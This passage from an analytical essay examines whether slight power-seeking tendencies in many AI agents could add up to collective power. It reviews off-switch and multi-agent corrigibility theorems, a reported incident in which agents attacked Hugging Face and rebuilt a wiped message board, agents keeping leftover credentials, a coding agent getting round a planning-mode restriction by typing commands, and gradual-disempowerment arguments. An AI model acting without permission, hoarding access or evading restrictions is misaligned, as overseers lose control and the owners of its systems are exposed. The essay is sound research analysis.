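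Anderson admits that the Hugging Face incident gives mixed evidence. The agents looked for others mainly after getting stuck, as the argument predicts. They also set up another message board after OpenAI unknowingly wiped an earlier one. But over several days and tens of thousands of messages, the group stayed focused on passing its tests. Anderson also says it is unclear whether ambitious goals spread more readily than modest ones, and cites Papadopoulos and colleagues, who found that the spread of harmful ideas between agents is easy to prevent for now.

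The weakest step in the argument is from persistence to ambition. A group of agents can be extremely persistent about something trivial, as the group that attacked Hugging Face was. Instrumental convergence partly answers this objection, since a group that persists with a trivial goal may still gather a great deal of access along the way, as this one did. The group would then be dangerous because of what it was willing to do, even though its goal remained small.

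Shutdowns may also affect ambitious groups of agents more than others. People are more likely to stop a group that attacks another company than one that quietly shares answers, because the attack is much easier to notice. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated the research model behind most of the attack and restricted access to it.

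## What formal results say about many weak agents together

The experiments and incidents with groups of agents each involved particular models, tasks and tools. A theorem could apply more generally, showing how a slight tendency in each agent affects the power that millions of them hold collectively. Existing mathematical results cover parts of this problem. Most concern either how players in a game limit one another's power or whether agents that accept human oversight when alone still accept it in a group.

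### POWER in a game with several players

The single-agent theorems are about POWER in environments that don't adapt to the agent. In 2021, Stavrianos worked with Turner to extend POWER to games, where what one player can achieve depends on what the others do.

Each player in such a game receives a goal at random, and then all players choose their actions at the same time. If σ describes how every player chooses, the POWER of player i is

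POWER(i, σ) = E[max f(t, a, σ)]

Here t is the player's goal and a is one of its possible actions. The function f is the player's expected reward from a if everyone else keeps choosing as σ describes. The maximum is over the player's possible actions, and E is the average over the player's possible goals.

The main result concerns constant-sum games, where the players' rewards always add up to the same number c, so one player's gain is always a loss to others. Stavrianos proved that the players' POWER adds up to at least c. This total equals c only at a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing only its own choices.

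The proof starts from the fact that a player's best action earns at least as much reward as whatever the player actually does. Summed over all players, this means total POWER is at least total reward, which is always c. The two are equal only if every player is choosing its best action.

Matching pennies is an example. Two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins 1 from the second if the sides match and loses 1 to the second if they differ, so c is zero. If both always play heads, the first player wins 1 and has a POWER of 1. The second loses 1 but could win 1 by switching to tails, so its POWER is also 1. If both choose heads or tails with equal probability, neither can expect more than zero from either side, so each has a POWER of zero.

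| How often each player shows heads | POWER of each player | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | 2 |
| 75% of the time | 0.5 | 1 |
| 55% of the time | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 50% of the time | 0 | 0 |

When players are weak, some power goes unclaimed because each could exploit the other's mistakes. As players improve, these opportunities disappear and power becomes scarce. Stavrianos suggests this fits an older intuition that agents won't fight over resources until they are fairly advanced. If so, today's weak optimizers may interfere with people less than their successors will, even if their tendencies stay the same.

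The players can't collect the unclaimed power, though. Two players who always show heads have a total POWER of 2, but only one of them can win. Each player's POWER is calculated as if the other players keep their strategies fixed, so the sum doesn't measure the power of a group whose members change strategies together.

The theorem also does not determine who has the power. Suppose a person holds one unit of some resource and two agents can each either act or do nothing. If both act, they take half a unit each, and otherwise the person keeps everything. Both agents doing nothing is a Nash equilibrium, because neither gains by acting alone, and both acting is another. Total POWER is 1 in each equilibrium, but the person has all of it in the first and none in the second. All the power could therefore shift from people to AI systems without changing the total.

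Most of the economy isn't constant-sum either, since trade can benefit both sides. Stavrianos suspected but didn't prove that players with identical goals would have as much total POWER as if everyone were helping each of them. This doesn't hold for every way they might play. If a vault opens only when two people both turn their keys, and neither is turning one, each has zero POWER even though both want it open.

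Stavrianos planned to extend the definition to games with many successive moves, an extension that any account of how power accumulates would need. Turner's later warning against treating reward functions as goals applies to this work too.

### Unrelated goals in a shared maze

Constant-sum games assume that players want opposite things, but most AI agents have goals unrelated to those of the people around them. Harris and Suo (2022) simulated this case in *Instrumental convergence* with two agents in a maze, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI.

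Each agent received a random reward between 0 and 1 for every combination of positions the two could occupy, and the two sets of rewards were independent. The human agent learned its best behaviour first, while the AI agent moved at random. Harris and Suo then froze the human agent's behaviour and let the AI agent learn the best response to it. They repeated this for many pairs of reward functions and calculated each agent's average POWER at every combination of positions.

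The maze had 31 open cells, which gives 961 combinations of positions for the two agents. Their POWER values were negatively correlated across these combinations in every version, so positions that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other, even though their goals were unrelated.

| How far ahead the agents plan | Agents can share a cell | Agents block each other |
|---|---|---|
| Not far (discount rate 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
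| Far (discount rate 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

When agents could block each other, short-sighted agents both lost options by standing next to each other, so they had a common interest in keeping apart. A far-sighted AI agent could instead benefit from blocking by trapping the human agent in a dead-end corridor, and its POWER was highest in the positions where it was about to be able to do so. This advantage appeared rather suddenly once the discount rate rose above about 0.9, which surprised Harris and Suo.

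Giving the agents partly shared goals reduced the conflict. On a simpler three-by-three grid, the correlation between the agents' POWER values was about −0.5 when their goals were unrelated, and it rose to zero when the correlation between their goals was about 0.2. Agents with identical goals agreed perfectly about which positions were valuable.

The result supports the idea that AI agents can harm people's prospects without wanting anything that people want. But part of the effect comes from the simulation's setup. When the agents could share a cell, neither could take anything from the other or block it. The AI agent affected the human agent only because rewards depended on both agents' positions, so each AI move changed what the human agent would earn in every cell.

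In most versions, the AI agent's POWER also hardly depended on where the human agent was. The human agent lost when the AI agent had more options, but the AI agent gained little when the human agent had fewer. Only the far-sighted AI agent that could block a corridor clearly benefited from restricting the human agent.

The gap in learning speed matters even more. Harris and Suo assume that a powerful AI learns much faster than people, so the human agent in their maze never adapts to its new rival. This is an extreme case, since companies that issue credentials to AI agents do change their rules after an incident, though slowly. The maze also contains a single AI agent that plays as well as possible, rather than many agents with slight instrumental tendencies. Harris and Suo describe their findings as anecdotal examples, not a systematic study, and say they could be wrong about how widely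 the conflict occurs.

### Small losses that add up for a bystander

One theorem links frequent small effects to a person's loss of power. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) considers an assistant that helps one user while a bystander shares the same surroundings. For example, a manager's scheduling assistant might keep reserving scarce meeting rooms, which makes it harder for everyone else to arrange their work.

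A person's empowerment is measured by how much their actions affect what happens next. The theorem compares the assistant with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. It considers actions that help the user but reduce the bystander's empowerment by at least some minimum amount. The bystander ends up with less empowerment than under the reference assistant if the number of extra actions of this kind, multiplied by that minimum, is greater than everything the bystander might gain in other ways.

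Suppose the scheduling assistant makes 1,000 decisions and takes a room from a colleague in 52% of them, compared with 50% for the reference. If the colleague loses 0.01 units in each of the 20 extra cases, the total loss is 0.2, ignoring any discounting of later losses. The colleague is worse off unless the assistant's other decisions make up for this loss.

The theorem is close to simple accounting, but it has the form the collective argument needs because it shows that a small excess matters once it occurs often enough. In simulations, the bystander lost empowerment on 27% to 96% of randomly generated grids, depending on the conditions, and more capable assistants didn't always do more damage.

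However, power here moves from the bystander to the user. The setting also has only one assistant, and neither person adapts to it. With a million assistants serving a million users, most people would be both users and bystanders, and the theorem doesn't determine whether they would gain or lose overall.

### Why one agent would let itself be switched off

Another line of work is about control instead of resources. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, models an agent that is unsure what its human overseer wants. For example, an agent deciding whether to delete a set of old backups can delete them immediately, ask the overseer, or switch itself off and leave them alone. Deleting them is worth u to the overseer, where u may be negative, and the agent wants whatever the overseer wants.

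The agent doesn't know u. The overseer does, but sometimes makes mistakes, and approves the deletion with probability

1/(1 + e^(−u/β))

The overseer's choices follow the same softmax rule, with β as the temperature, so a higher β makes the overseer less reliable. Asking is useful because the overseer will probably stop a harmful deletion. If the overseer is perfectly rational, an uncertain agent always does at least as well by asking.

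If the overseer makes mistakes, the agent has to weigh them against its own. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, worked out exactly where the balance lies for an agent whose belief about u follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. (This σ has nothing to do with the one in the definition of POWER.) The agent is corrigible, meaning that it does at least as well by asking as by either alternative, when

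|μ| ≤ σ²/2β

If σ and β are both 1, the agent asks when it expects the deletion to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5. If it expects more than 0.5, it deletes the backups without asking. If it learns more and σ falls to 0.5, the upper limit falls to 0.125, so a better-informed agent asks less often. A more reliable overseer raises the upper limit.

Below −0.5, the agent switches itself off without asking, because it is fairly sure the deletion would be harmful. This is also a failure of corrigibility under the definition, although it leaves the agent with less power.

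### Two agents that stop asking

Agrawal and colleagues then asked whether a group of corrigible agents is itself corrigible. Each agent has its own action and its own choice between acting, asking and switching off. A group counts as corrigible if everyone asking is a Nash equilibrium, and if in every equilibrium each agent does at least as well by asking as by the alternatives. (They consider only equilibria in which agents don't choose at random.)

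The answer depends on how the actions combine. If two actions together are worth the sum of what each is worth alone, any choice by the second agent adds the same amount to each of the first agent's three options. That amount cancels out when the first agent compares its options, so an agent that would ask when alone still asks. The proof extends to any number of agents, whatever their beliefs.

This result is reassuring for a million agents doing separate jobs. If the jobs don't affect one another's value, developers can check each agent alone and know that the group will also defer to people. But agents that share a server, a budget or a queue do affect one another.

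Agrawal and colleagues illustrate the problem with two agents that each control one advertising campaign. A marketing manager can stop either campaign. If both run, they share a budget, and the profit is 0.4 times what the first would earn alone plus 0.6 times what the second would. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48, with σ and β equal to 1.

If the other agent had switched off, each agent would ask the manager, since 0.48 is below 0.5. The table shows what each agent expects when both are active, with the first agent's figure first. It leaves out switching off, which neither agent would choose here.

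| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 asks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| Agent 1 asks | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

If both ask, the first agent expects 0.39, but it could raise this to 0.41 by launching its campaign without asking. The second agent would then expect 0.10 if it also launched without asking, and only 0.03 if it asked. Both acting without permission is the only equilibrium, even though each agent expects far less from it than from both asking.

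An advantage of 0.02 is enough to start this. If the first agent asked, the manager could run only the second campaign, which the agent expects to lose money. The agent can rule that out by acting first.

Both agents want to maximize the firm's profit, and they disagree only about which campaign will do that. Neither wants power for itself, so a group of agents can stop deferring to people without any of the instrumental goals that the rest of the argument relies on.

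The example assumes that both agents notice and act on very small differences. Weak optimization makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it. If the agents instead choose by softmax at a temperature of 0.1, and each expects the other to do the same, then with the figures above each would act without asking a little under half the time if the other had switched off. With both active, the first would do so about 63% of the time and the second about 60%.

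### How little it takes, and how many agents

Whether an agent asks before acting generally depends on how much its action adds, given what the others are doing. Suppose two actions are worth 0.15 more together than separately. An agent that expects its own action to be worth 0.4 would ask if it were alone, because 0.4 is below the threshold of 0.5. If the other agent acts, the first agent expects to add 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55, so it acts without asking.

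The same algebra applies when many other agents act. If each other active agent adds a bonus of only 0.001, an agent among 101 others expects to add 0.501. It is then an equilibrium for all 102 to act without permission, although each would have asked permission if alone. If the agents instead crowd one another, so that each additional one subtracts 0.001, an agent among 901 others expects to do harm and switches itself off.

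This is the clearest case in which a negligible interaction between pairs of agents becomes decisive in a large group. It requires the bonus to keep growing with the number of agents, which might be true of a shared software project but is very unlikely for a million unrelated database jobs.

Agrawal and colleagues call the additive case a knife edge because even a slight departure from it can break the guarantee. They also report failures for many other ways of combining actions. But only agents close to the limit are fragile. An agent that expects its action to be worth 0.1 would keep asking with a bonus of up to 0.4. Not every failure increases agents' power. In one set of cases the researchers plotted, where each agent considers the two campaigns equally promising, agents sometimes switched off without asking, but no agent acted without asking in any equilibrium.

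In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) analysed an earlier two-agent version with a human who follows a fixed strategy. They found that, under some conditions, an agent became more likely to ask for supervision as the human became less rational. Results like this are hard to predict, which is a reason not to assume that the advertising example is typical.

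These models also leave a lot out. Apart from the additive theorem, Agrawal and colleagues mainly study two agents with one overseer. The agents choose at the same time, can't communicate and don't update their beliefs. Their actions don't affect later games, so nothing accumulates. The agents in the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, talked constantly and learned from one another for days.

### Proofs that safe agents can form an unsafe group

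Other theorems concern what a group can do rather than what it would choose. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents may be able to reach a forbidden capability together even if neither can reach it alone. The smallest example has three capabilities, the third of which requires both of the others. For instance, if one agent can read payroll records and another can send email outside the company, together they can leak the records.

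In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) reach the same conclusion about groups. They also prove that no program can determine, for every agent that runs code, whether it will ever run something dangerous. If memory and running time are limited, a program can determine this, but doing so can take an impractical amount of computation.

Both results show that checking agents one by one can't rule out a dangerous group. But they prove only that dangerous combinations are possible, and these may never occur in practice. Estimating how much power agents would accumulate requires knowing how often they find and use such combinations.

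### When a slight lean becomes a certainty

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a many-agent theorem with a measured tendency, though it is about word choice. Its agents play a naming game in which two meet at random, each picks one of two words, and both score points if the words match. The agents remember their last few meetings and try to match their next partner.

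Flint and colleagues measured how likely four language models were to pick each word for every possible memory. They then used these probabilities to simulate groups much larger than they could afford to run with the models themselves. For a very large group, they described the average behaviour with the equation

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

where x_k is the share of agents whose memory is in state k, and P_k(i, j) is the chance that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting one in state j. Chance plays no part in this equation, so the starting point determines the outcome.

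The simulations matched the formal result once groups were large enough. When GPT-4o agents had to agree on either "White" or "African", the share of runs that ended in "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and 100% as the group grew. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

The group's choice didn't always match its members' initial preference. Llama agents on their own leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more reversed this. Some models with no initial preference still produced groups that strongly favoured one word. A slight tendency measured in a lone agent may therefore not predict the size or direction of the tendency in a group.

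*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports a similar result for opinions. Across nine models and a hundred pairs of opposing positions, agents had their own leanings but also tended to follow the majority. Groups could get stuck in a position opposite to their members' own leanings, and a few hostile agents could push them there permanently.

These results show that a slight bias can become a uniform habit in a large group. They don't automatically extend to resources, because the agents benefited from agreeing. An agent that keeps a spare key gains nothing extra when others keep theirs, unless they share. It might still copy them if it treats what other agents do as evidence of what is normal. Words are also free and can't be used up, so agents that agree on one take nothing away from people.

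### Influence that carries over

For accumulation over time, the most developed model has a single AI system and a single person. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, considers an adviser that can only talk. Let r be the share of the person's behaviour that follows its advice. After each round,

new r = (1 − δ) × r + η × (1 − r)

Here η is how strongly a message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If the adviser builds reliance constantly, r approaches η/(η + δ). When η is 1% and δ is 9%, r levels off at 10%. Persistence matters here as it does with leftover keys, because if reliance never fades, even a very small η eventually brings r close to 1.

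The adviser earns the user's approval, and a user who relies on it more approves more readily. In Oberman's example, a message that builds reliance immediately lowers approval by 0.1 units, while full reliance would add 1 unit per round. With a discount rate of 0.95, if reliance doesn't fade and the relationship never ends, the best strategy is to build reliance for 64 rounds, until it reaches about 47%, and then just give the best answers. If the system periodically forgets everything, building reliance is worthwhile when it forgets after 16 rounds but not after 15.

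This is a precise argument for the services that delete memory, since deleting it removes the motive as well as the gains. Deletion doesn't undo what the person has already done on the system's advice. Oberman also limits the guarantees to one relationship at a time, so they don't cover a society where everyone has an adviser and the people who set the limits rely on advisers too.

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), an older economic paper, models resources explicitly. In its model, an AI that wants paperclips invests in the ability to take resources from people, and can seize whatever belongs to anyone less powerful than itself. It has to start with the weakest people because it needs their resources to overcome stronger ones, so its holdings compound at people's expense. However, the model has one extremely capable AI that optimizes without restraint, which is nearly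 the opposite of a million weak ones.

### The missing theorem

To show whether slight tendencies add up to collective power, a theorem would need to cover many agents, each with a small tendency whose size has been measured. The agents would have to draw on limited resources that people also use, and some of what they gained would have to remain available for later tasks. The theorem would also need to model people as players who notice losses and respond. It would then give the conditions under which AI systems' share of these resources rises, and by how much.

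A search of the literature up to early December 2026 finds no theorem that establishes whether slight instrumental tendencies in individual agents add up to collective power. Each ingredient of such a theorem appears in some existing work, but the search found no work that combines them all.

| Work | AI agents | Size of the lean | Limited resource | What carries over | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
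| Stavrianos | Any number | Not specified | Fixed total reward | Nothing | Could be players, with no special role |
| Harris and Suo | One | Best possible play | Room in a maze | Positions | One, who never adapts |
| Yang, Cakmak and colleagues | One | Relative to a reference assistant | Room on a grid | Positions | Two, who never adapt |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Mainly two | Not measured | None | Nothing | One overseer with a fixed rule |
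| Flint and colleagues | Two to very many | Measured in language models | None | Memory of recent meetings | None |
| Oberman | One | Best possible play | One person's reliance | Reliance | One |

Combining these results wouldn't fill the gap. The naming game assumes that agents gain by agreeing, but agents competing for a fixed resource gain when others hold back. The additive theorem covers a million agents because it assumes that none affects the value of another's work, which rules out competition for the same resource.

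The hardest part is probably how people respond. Suppose that each year AI systems pick up 1% of people's holdings and people reclaim 10% of what AI systems hold. The AI share levels off at about 9%. If the AI systems' tendency to acquire were a hundred times weaker, their share would level off at about 0.1%.

But people may pay less attention to a smaller problem. Suppose the percentage of AI holdings that people reclaim each year equals the AI share, so they reclaim 10% a year when AI systems hold 10% of the total and 1% a year when AI systems hold 1%. The stronger tendency still leads to a share of roughly 9%, but the weaker one now leads to about 1%. Assuming a fixed response would therefore understate the final share by a factor of ten for the weaker tendency, which is the closer match to a slight lean in each agent.

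## Whether the total would be in the hands of AI systems or of people

A calculation in which AI systems gain 1% of people's holdings every year assumes that each resource belongs either to AI systems or to people, but real resources are harder to sort. Suppose agents come to run a tenth of a country's bank accounts, computing time and work schedules. A tenth of the power might then belong to AI systems or to the companies that use the agents. Any resources that the agents hold but nobody ever uses give power to no one.

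### Three tests of control

Three questions help sort such cases: who owns the resource, who decides in practice how it is used, and whether people can take it back without intolerable losses. The table applies them to three invented examples.

| Resource | Who owns it | Who decides its use in practice | What it costs to take it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unused credential | The company | Nobody, until someone finds it | Almost nothing, once the company knows it exists |
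| A trading account run by an agent | The investor | The agent, within the investor's limits | The cost of selling what is in it |
| An agent that schedules a hospital's work | The hospital | Mostly the agent | Possibly months of delayed operations |

For now, the credential gives no one more power. The trading agent has more control, but only over individual trades, because an investor who can close the account at any time still decides what happens to the money in the long run.

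Taking resources back can cost much more when a whole group does it at once than when one member does it alone. Suppose people trade $50 million of a company's shares on a normal day. One investor can sell $50,000 worth without moving the price. But if agents have bought $50,000 worth for each of 10,000 investors, and all the investors close their accounts on the same day, they would try to sell $500 million, ten times the normal volume, and the price would probably collapse.

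The hospital has the strongest legal position but the weakest practical one. It owns the operating theatres and can switch the agent off at any moment. Suppose it carries out 1,200 operations a week and used to employ twelve schedulers, who arranged 100 each, but now employs two. If it switched the agent off, those two could arrange only 200 operations a week, and the other 1,000 would have to wait each week until the hospital had hired and trained ten more people. This would happen even if the agent did nothing to resist, because the hospital no longer has enough schedulers to do the work without it.

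A company's settings don't reliably show who decides in practice. Chen and colleagues worked out which participants must act together to bring about each of their 599 security-relevant outcomes. When OpenAI's Codex asks its user for approval, 279 of the 597 outcomes it can achieve require both the agent and the user. In a mode where Codex handles approvals automatically, the same 279 still require two participants, but the second is another language model instead of a person.

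OpenCode, another coding agent, has a planning mode that restricts ordinary file editing. Chen and colleagues found that the agent could still make the same changes by typing commands. In both modes they tested, no outcome required the user's participation. They also found that a helper started by the main agent often has all the main agent's authority, so stopping one agent may leave another that can do the same things.

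### How the law treats property held through an agent

US law does not recognise AI systems as legal persons with rights and duties of their own, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). Money in an agent's trading account therefore belongs to a person or a company. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have banned legal personhood for AI, and legislators in twelve states have introduced such bills since 2022. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). AI systems were not legal persons before these laws, so the laws' main effect for now is to stop judges from granting them that status.

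*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) distinguishes legal personhood, which lets someone have rights and duties, from legal agency, the ability to create or change them by acting. Children have legal personhood but only part of legal agency, so a child can own a house but generally can't sign a contract to sell it. An AI agent is in nearly the opposite position in practice, because it owns nothing but can often buy, sell and place orders for its owner. A law that stops AI systems from owning property does not affect the control they have through these transactions.

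An AI agent can run a business. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026 as an experiment. An agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets the prices and hires the employees. The bans on AI personhood don't settle whether an AI system may run a company, though bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin would bar AI systems from holding corporate office.

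Delaware, where more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are registered, is considering a new type of company that an AI agent would formally manage. The state's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and John Nay, chief executive of Norm Ai, set out the plan in Fortune (2026). At the agent's direction, the company could own and sell property, take on debts and go to court. Its single member, either a person or another organisation, would have to give it enough money to operate. The member would be liable for the company's debts only if they underfunded it or used it for fraud or a wilful violation of the law. The company would also have to keep a log of its activities.

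TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that nobody had introduced the bill in Delaware's legislature by 19 November 2026, and that a congressional committee chairman had asked the state for documents about it. These companies could operate only inside a supervised trial, but Quinn notes that the draft would exempt many of the records they give to regulators from freedom of information requests. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) points out that one of the plan's two authors would help run the trial and the other founded the firm building it.

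Such a company would legally own its property, but the agent would decide how to use it from day to day. How easily people could take the property back would depend on the powers the final law gave to the member and the state.

Ownership could also look much more scattered than it is. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026), Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank considers what would happen if AI entities had limited liability. Because they cost almost nothing to create, an owner could split one business into many entities with very little money in each. If they all ran on the same model, one defect could make them all cause harm at once. A register might then list a thousand small AI companies even though one person owned them all and one developer could change how they all behaved.

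Legal rights for AI systems would not necessarily prevent people from taking control back. Alexander and Simon (2026) argue in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that even if some future systems had a right to continued existence, US law would allow people to suspend them in almost every case where safety required it, as long as their weights and state were stored. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) are more worried, and argue in *The Rights Monster* that personhood for today's leading systems would be disastrous. AI Frontiers accepts that the right to own property could help a capable AI system accumulate wealth, but adds that a sufficiently powerful one might do so without legal status. The legal question hardly matters for the hospital, which already has every right to switch the agent off but depends on it too much to do so.

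### The case that scattered holdings are clutter

Leftover keys give nobody power while they lie unused. Even an agent that tried to use an enormous stock of them might gain little, because doing anything ambitious takes particular resources at the same time, and the stock may be very unlikely to contain the right combination. Suppose a plan requires working keys to ten particular systems, and agents have left a usable key in one system out of every hundred. If the keys are scattered at random, the chance that all ten systems have one is (1/100)^10, or 1 in 10^20.

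The holders are not a single party either, and each owner can cancel its own agents' access without asking anyone else.

Intruders can use leftover credentials too, and they have a clear reason to, whereas an agent whose task is over usually has none. So intruders would probably be the first people to gain power from a large stock of forgotten credentials. That would be a serious security problem for the companies that own the systems, but it wouldn't shift power to AI.

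This argument is convincing for things that nobody is using. It is weaker for money, which is useful in any combination, and it doesn't apply to the hospital's schedule, which the agent controls every day. It also depends on agents not searching for what others have left behind. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did search, and they shared what they found, so the keys they had were not a random selection.

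### The case that no common aim is needed

People can also lose the ability to steer a system when none of its agents are working together. Suppose a bank wants to change how it approves loans, and 5,000 agents each run a small part of the process. The change works only if every agent gives up its old permissions. Each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of keeping one, perhaps because it judges that its current job isn't quite finished. The chance that all 5,000 comply is

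0.999^5000 ≈ 0.7%

The bank will therefore almost always fail at the first attempt, although on average only five agents are in the way. Those five don't need to know about each other or care about loans. A railway company that has to buy land from 5,000 owners faces the same problem, because owners can delay the railway without conspiring.

The bank could easily deal with the five agents if it knew which five they were. But as *Agents of Chaos* showed, it can't rely on the agents' own reports, so it has to check all 5,000. At ten minutes each, that takes about 830 hours, or five months of work for one person. A bank making a change like this every month would need about five full-time checkers, and might decide to make fewer changes.

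In this example the bank loses power, but no AI system gains any. The five agents can't use their old permissions to do anything they couldn't do before. Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* mostly assumes that AI systems will acquire substantial power, and asks whether people would be disempowered as a result. The bank example shows that people can also lose power without AI systems gaining it, so a measure of the power AI systems hold would miss most of the bank's loss.

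How serious the problem is depends mainly on how the bank withdraws permissions. If an administrator can cancel all 5,000 from one place, the bank doesn't need the agents' cooperation, and withdrawing them takes almost no effort. If the permissions are spread across outside suppliers, each with its own procedures, the bank may have to go through them one by one.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, accepts that slight, uncoordinated power-seeking by many AI systems could disempower humans, and calls that threat "kinda understudied".

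### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could also lose influence when no agent overreaches. In their account, people keep the economy, culture and the state roughly in line with human interests both explicitly, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because institutions can't work without them. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it can't safely neglect them all, and soldiers can refuse an order.

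Kulveit and colleagues think the implicit influence matters more, and that people underestimate it because they have never lived without it. The nearest existing example is a state that gets most of its money from oil. Such a state depends less on taxes from its citizens, so it has less reason to listen to them. If AI systems did most of the work and taxes on their profits funded most public spending, many governments could be in a similar position.

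Competition would drive the change. A firm that insisted on human oversight of every decision would lose business to one that didn't, and a country that kept people in charge of its defence might fall behind its rivals. Trying to fix one problem could also make another worse. A state might tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them.

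The result could be relative or absolute human disempowerment. In the relative case, people become richer but have less and less say over what the economy produces. In the absolute case, they can no longer afford necessities such as food or energy because AI systems use the same land and energy more profitably.

In *Gradual Empowerment?*, a reply on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen asks, "When were humans ever in control to begin with?" He points out that a single person has almost no bargaining power against a society united against them, but societies rarely unite against anyone except extreme criminals, because there isn't enough collusion. AI systems in China and America seem unlikely to collude either, so he expects checks and balances to last and people to own much of the AI.

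The point about collusion is a good reply to fears of a coordinated takeover, but it doesn't answer Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument requires no collusion. Each hospital can dismiss its schedulers for its own reasons. It is harder to answer Cowen's question of what people would lose if they never steered the economy. One answer is that control comes in degrees. The hospital never controlled everything that happened in it, but it has lost the ability to change its scheduling system in a week.

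*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions the economic argument in particular. If human work no longer earns wages, income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. Competition gives AI systems no reason to own capital, because an owner can let agents make as much money as possible unsupervised and still keep the profits. It therefore predicts that power would concentrate in a few people. Its guess is that everyone losing power to well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It adds that a slow process would give people time to respond.

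People could remain the owners, as the objection shows, but an owner who never supervises the agents has already stopped making the decisions. Whether that matters depends on how closely the agents follow the owner's wishes and how easily the owner could take back the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that close supervision could keep up with so much fast, complex AI work. They also cite an argument by Millidge that owning capital may not preserve power when technology changes quickly. English landowners, for example, were in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

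In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes the problem worse, and that they describe a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. In the past, people have organised against new technologies and redirected them. Jedlička expects serious social conflict over AI, possibly before the most advanced systems arrive.

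The bills on AI personhood are some evidence for Jedlička's view, since legislators in a dozen states have reacted to a change that has hardly begun. But most of this resistance so far concerns what AI systems may own, and it would not help a hospital that had lost its schedulers.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) extends the original argument to public institutions. It argues that once AI systems allocate resources, human deliberation looks slow and expensive, and institutions seeking efficiency will remove it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studies how people use chatbots, is more careful about what counts as a loss. It argues that deferring to an AI system disempowers people only when it leaves them with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgments that aren't their own. By that standard, a hospital that lets an AI system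 set its schedule but still understands and approves of the results has lost less than one that no longer checks them.

### What people hand over and what agents take

If delegation alone can shift control to AI systems, a growing AI share of control is not evidence that agents tend to take more than they need. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money they spend unsupervised. These figures would be useful, but they would not distinguish control that people handed over from control that agents took.

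*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a single agent designed to care about human welfare could still rationally act in a way that leaves people with authority in name only, even if it had no harmful final goal and faced no competition from other systems. Competition between many systems could produce the same result, so one couldn't tell from the result alone whether competition had caused it.

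To separate the contributions, suppose a company has $100 million in cash, computing time and other resources it can price, and its agents run $30.9 million of this. The table divides that amount by how the agents came to run it, and the last column shows how much the company couldn't take back within a month without serious disruption.

| How agents came to run it | Amount | Hard to take back |
|---|---|---|
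| Managers handed it over for work still in progress | $30.0 million | $1.50 million |
| Agents took it beyond what their tasks needed | $0.3 million | $0.12 million |
| Agents did not return it after their tasks ended | $0.6 million | $0.30 million |
| Total | $30.9 million | $1.92 million |

At most, the agents' tendency accounts for the last two sources, which make up about 3% of what the agents run but 22% of what is hard to take back, because the company has no record of some of what came from them. A slight tendency can therefore account for a much larger share of what is hard to take back than of the total. But if the company had dismissed the staff who used to do the agents' work, $15 million of what it handed over might be hard to take back, and the tendency would account for less than 3% of the amount that is hard to take back.

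Even the $0.6 million that agents did not return overstates the tendency, since agents kept some of it only because a manager set a late expiry date. The company could measure how much by giving the same jobs and permissions to an ordinary script that makes no choices. If the script left $0.45 million unreturned, the tendency would explain only the other $0.15 million. Adding the $0.3 million that agents took would bring the total due to the tendency to $0.45 million, or about 1.5% of everything the agents run.

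If managers handed over twice as much and everything else grew in proportion, the agents would run $61.8 million instead of $30.9 million, although they would be no more inclined to take things than before. Eliminating that tendency would reduce the new total by $0.9 million. Handing over 10% less would reduce it by about $6.2 million, partly because agents that receive less have fewer chances to take or keep something.

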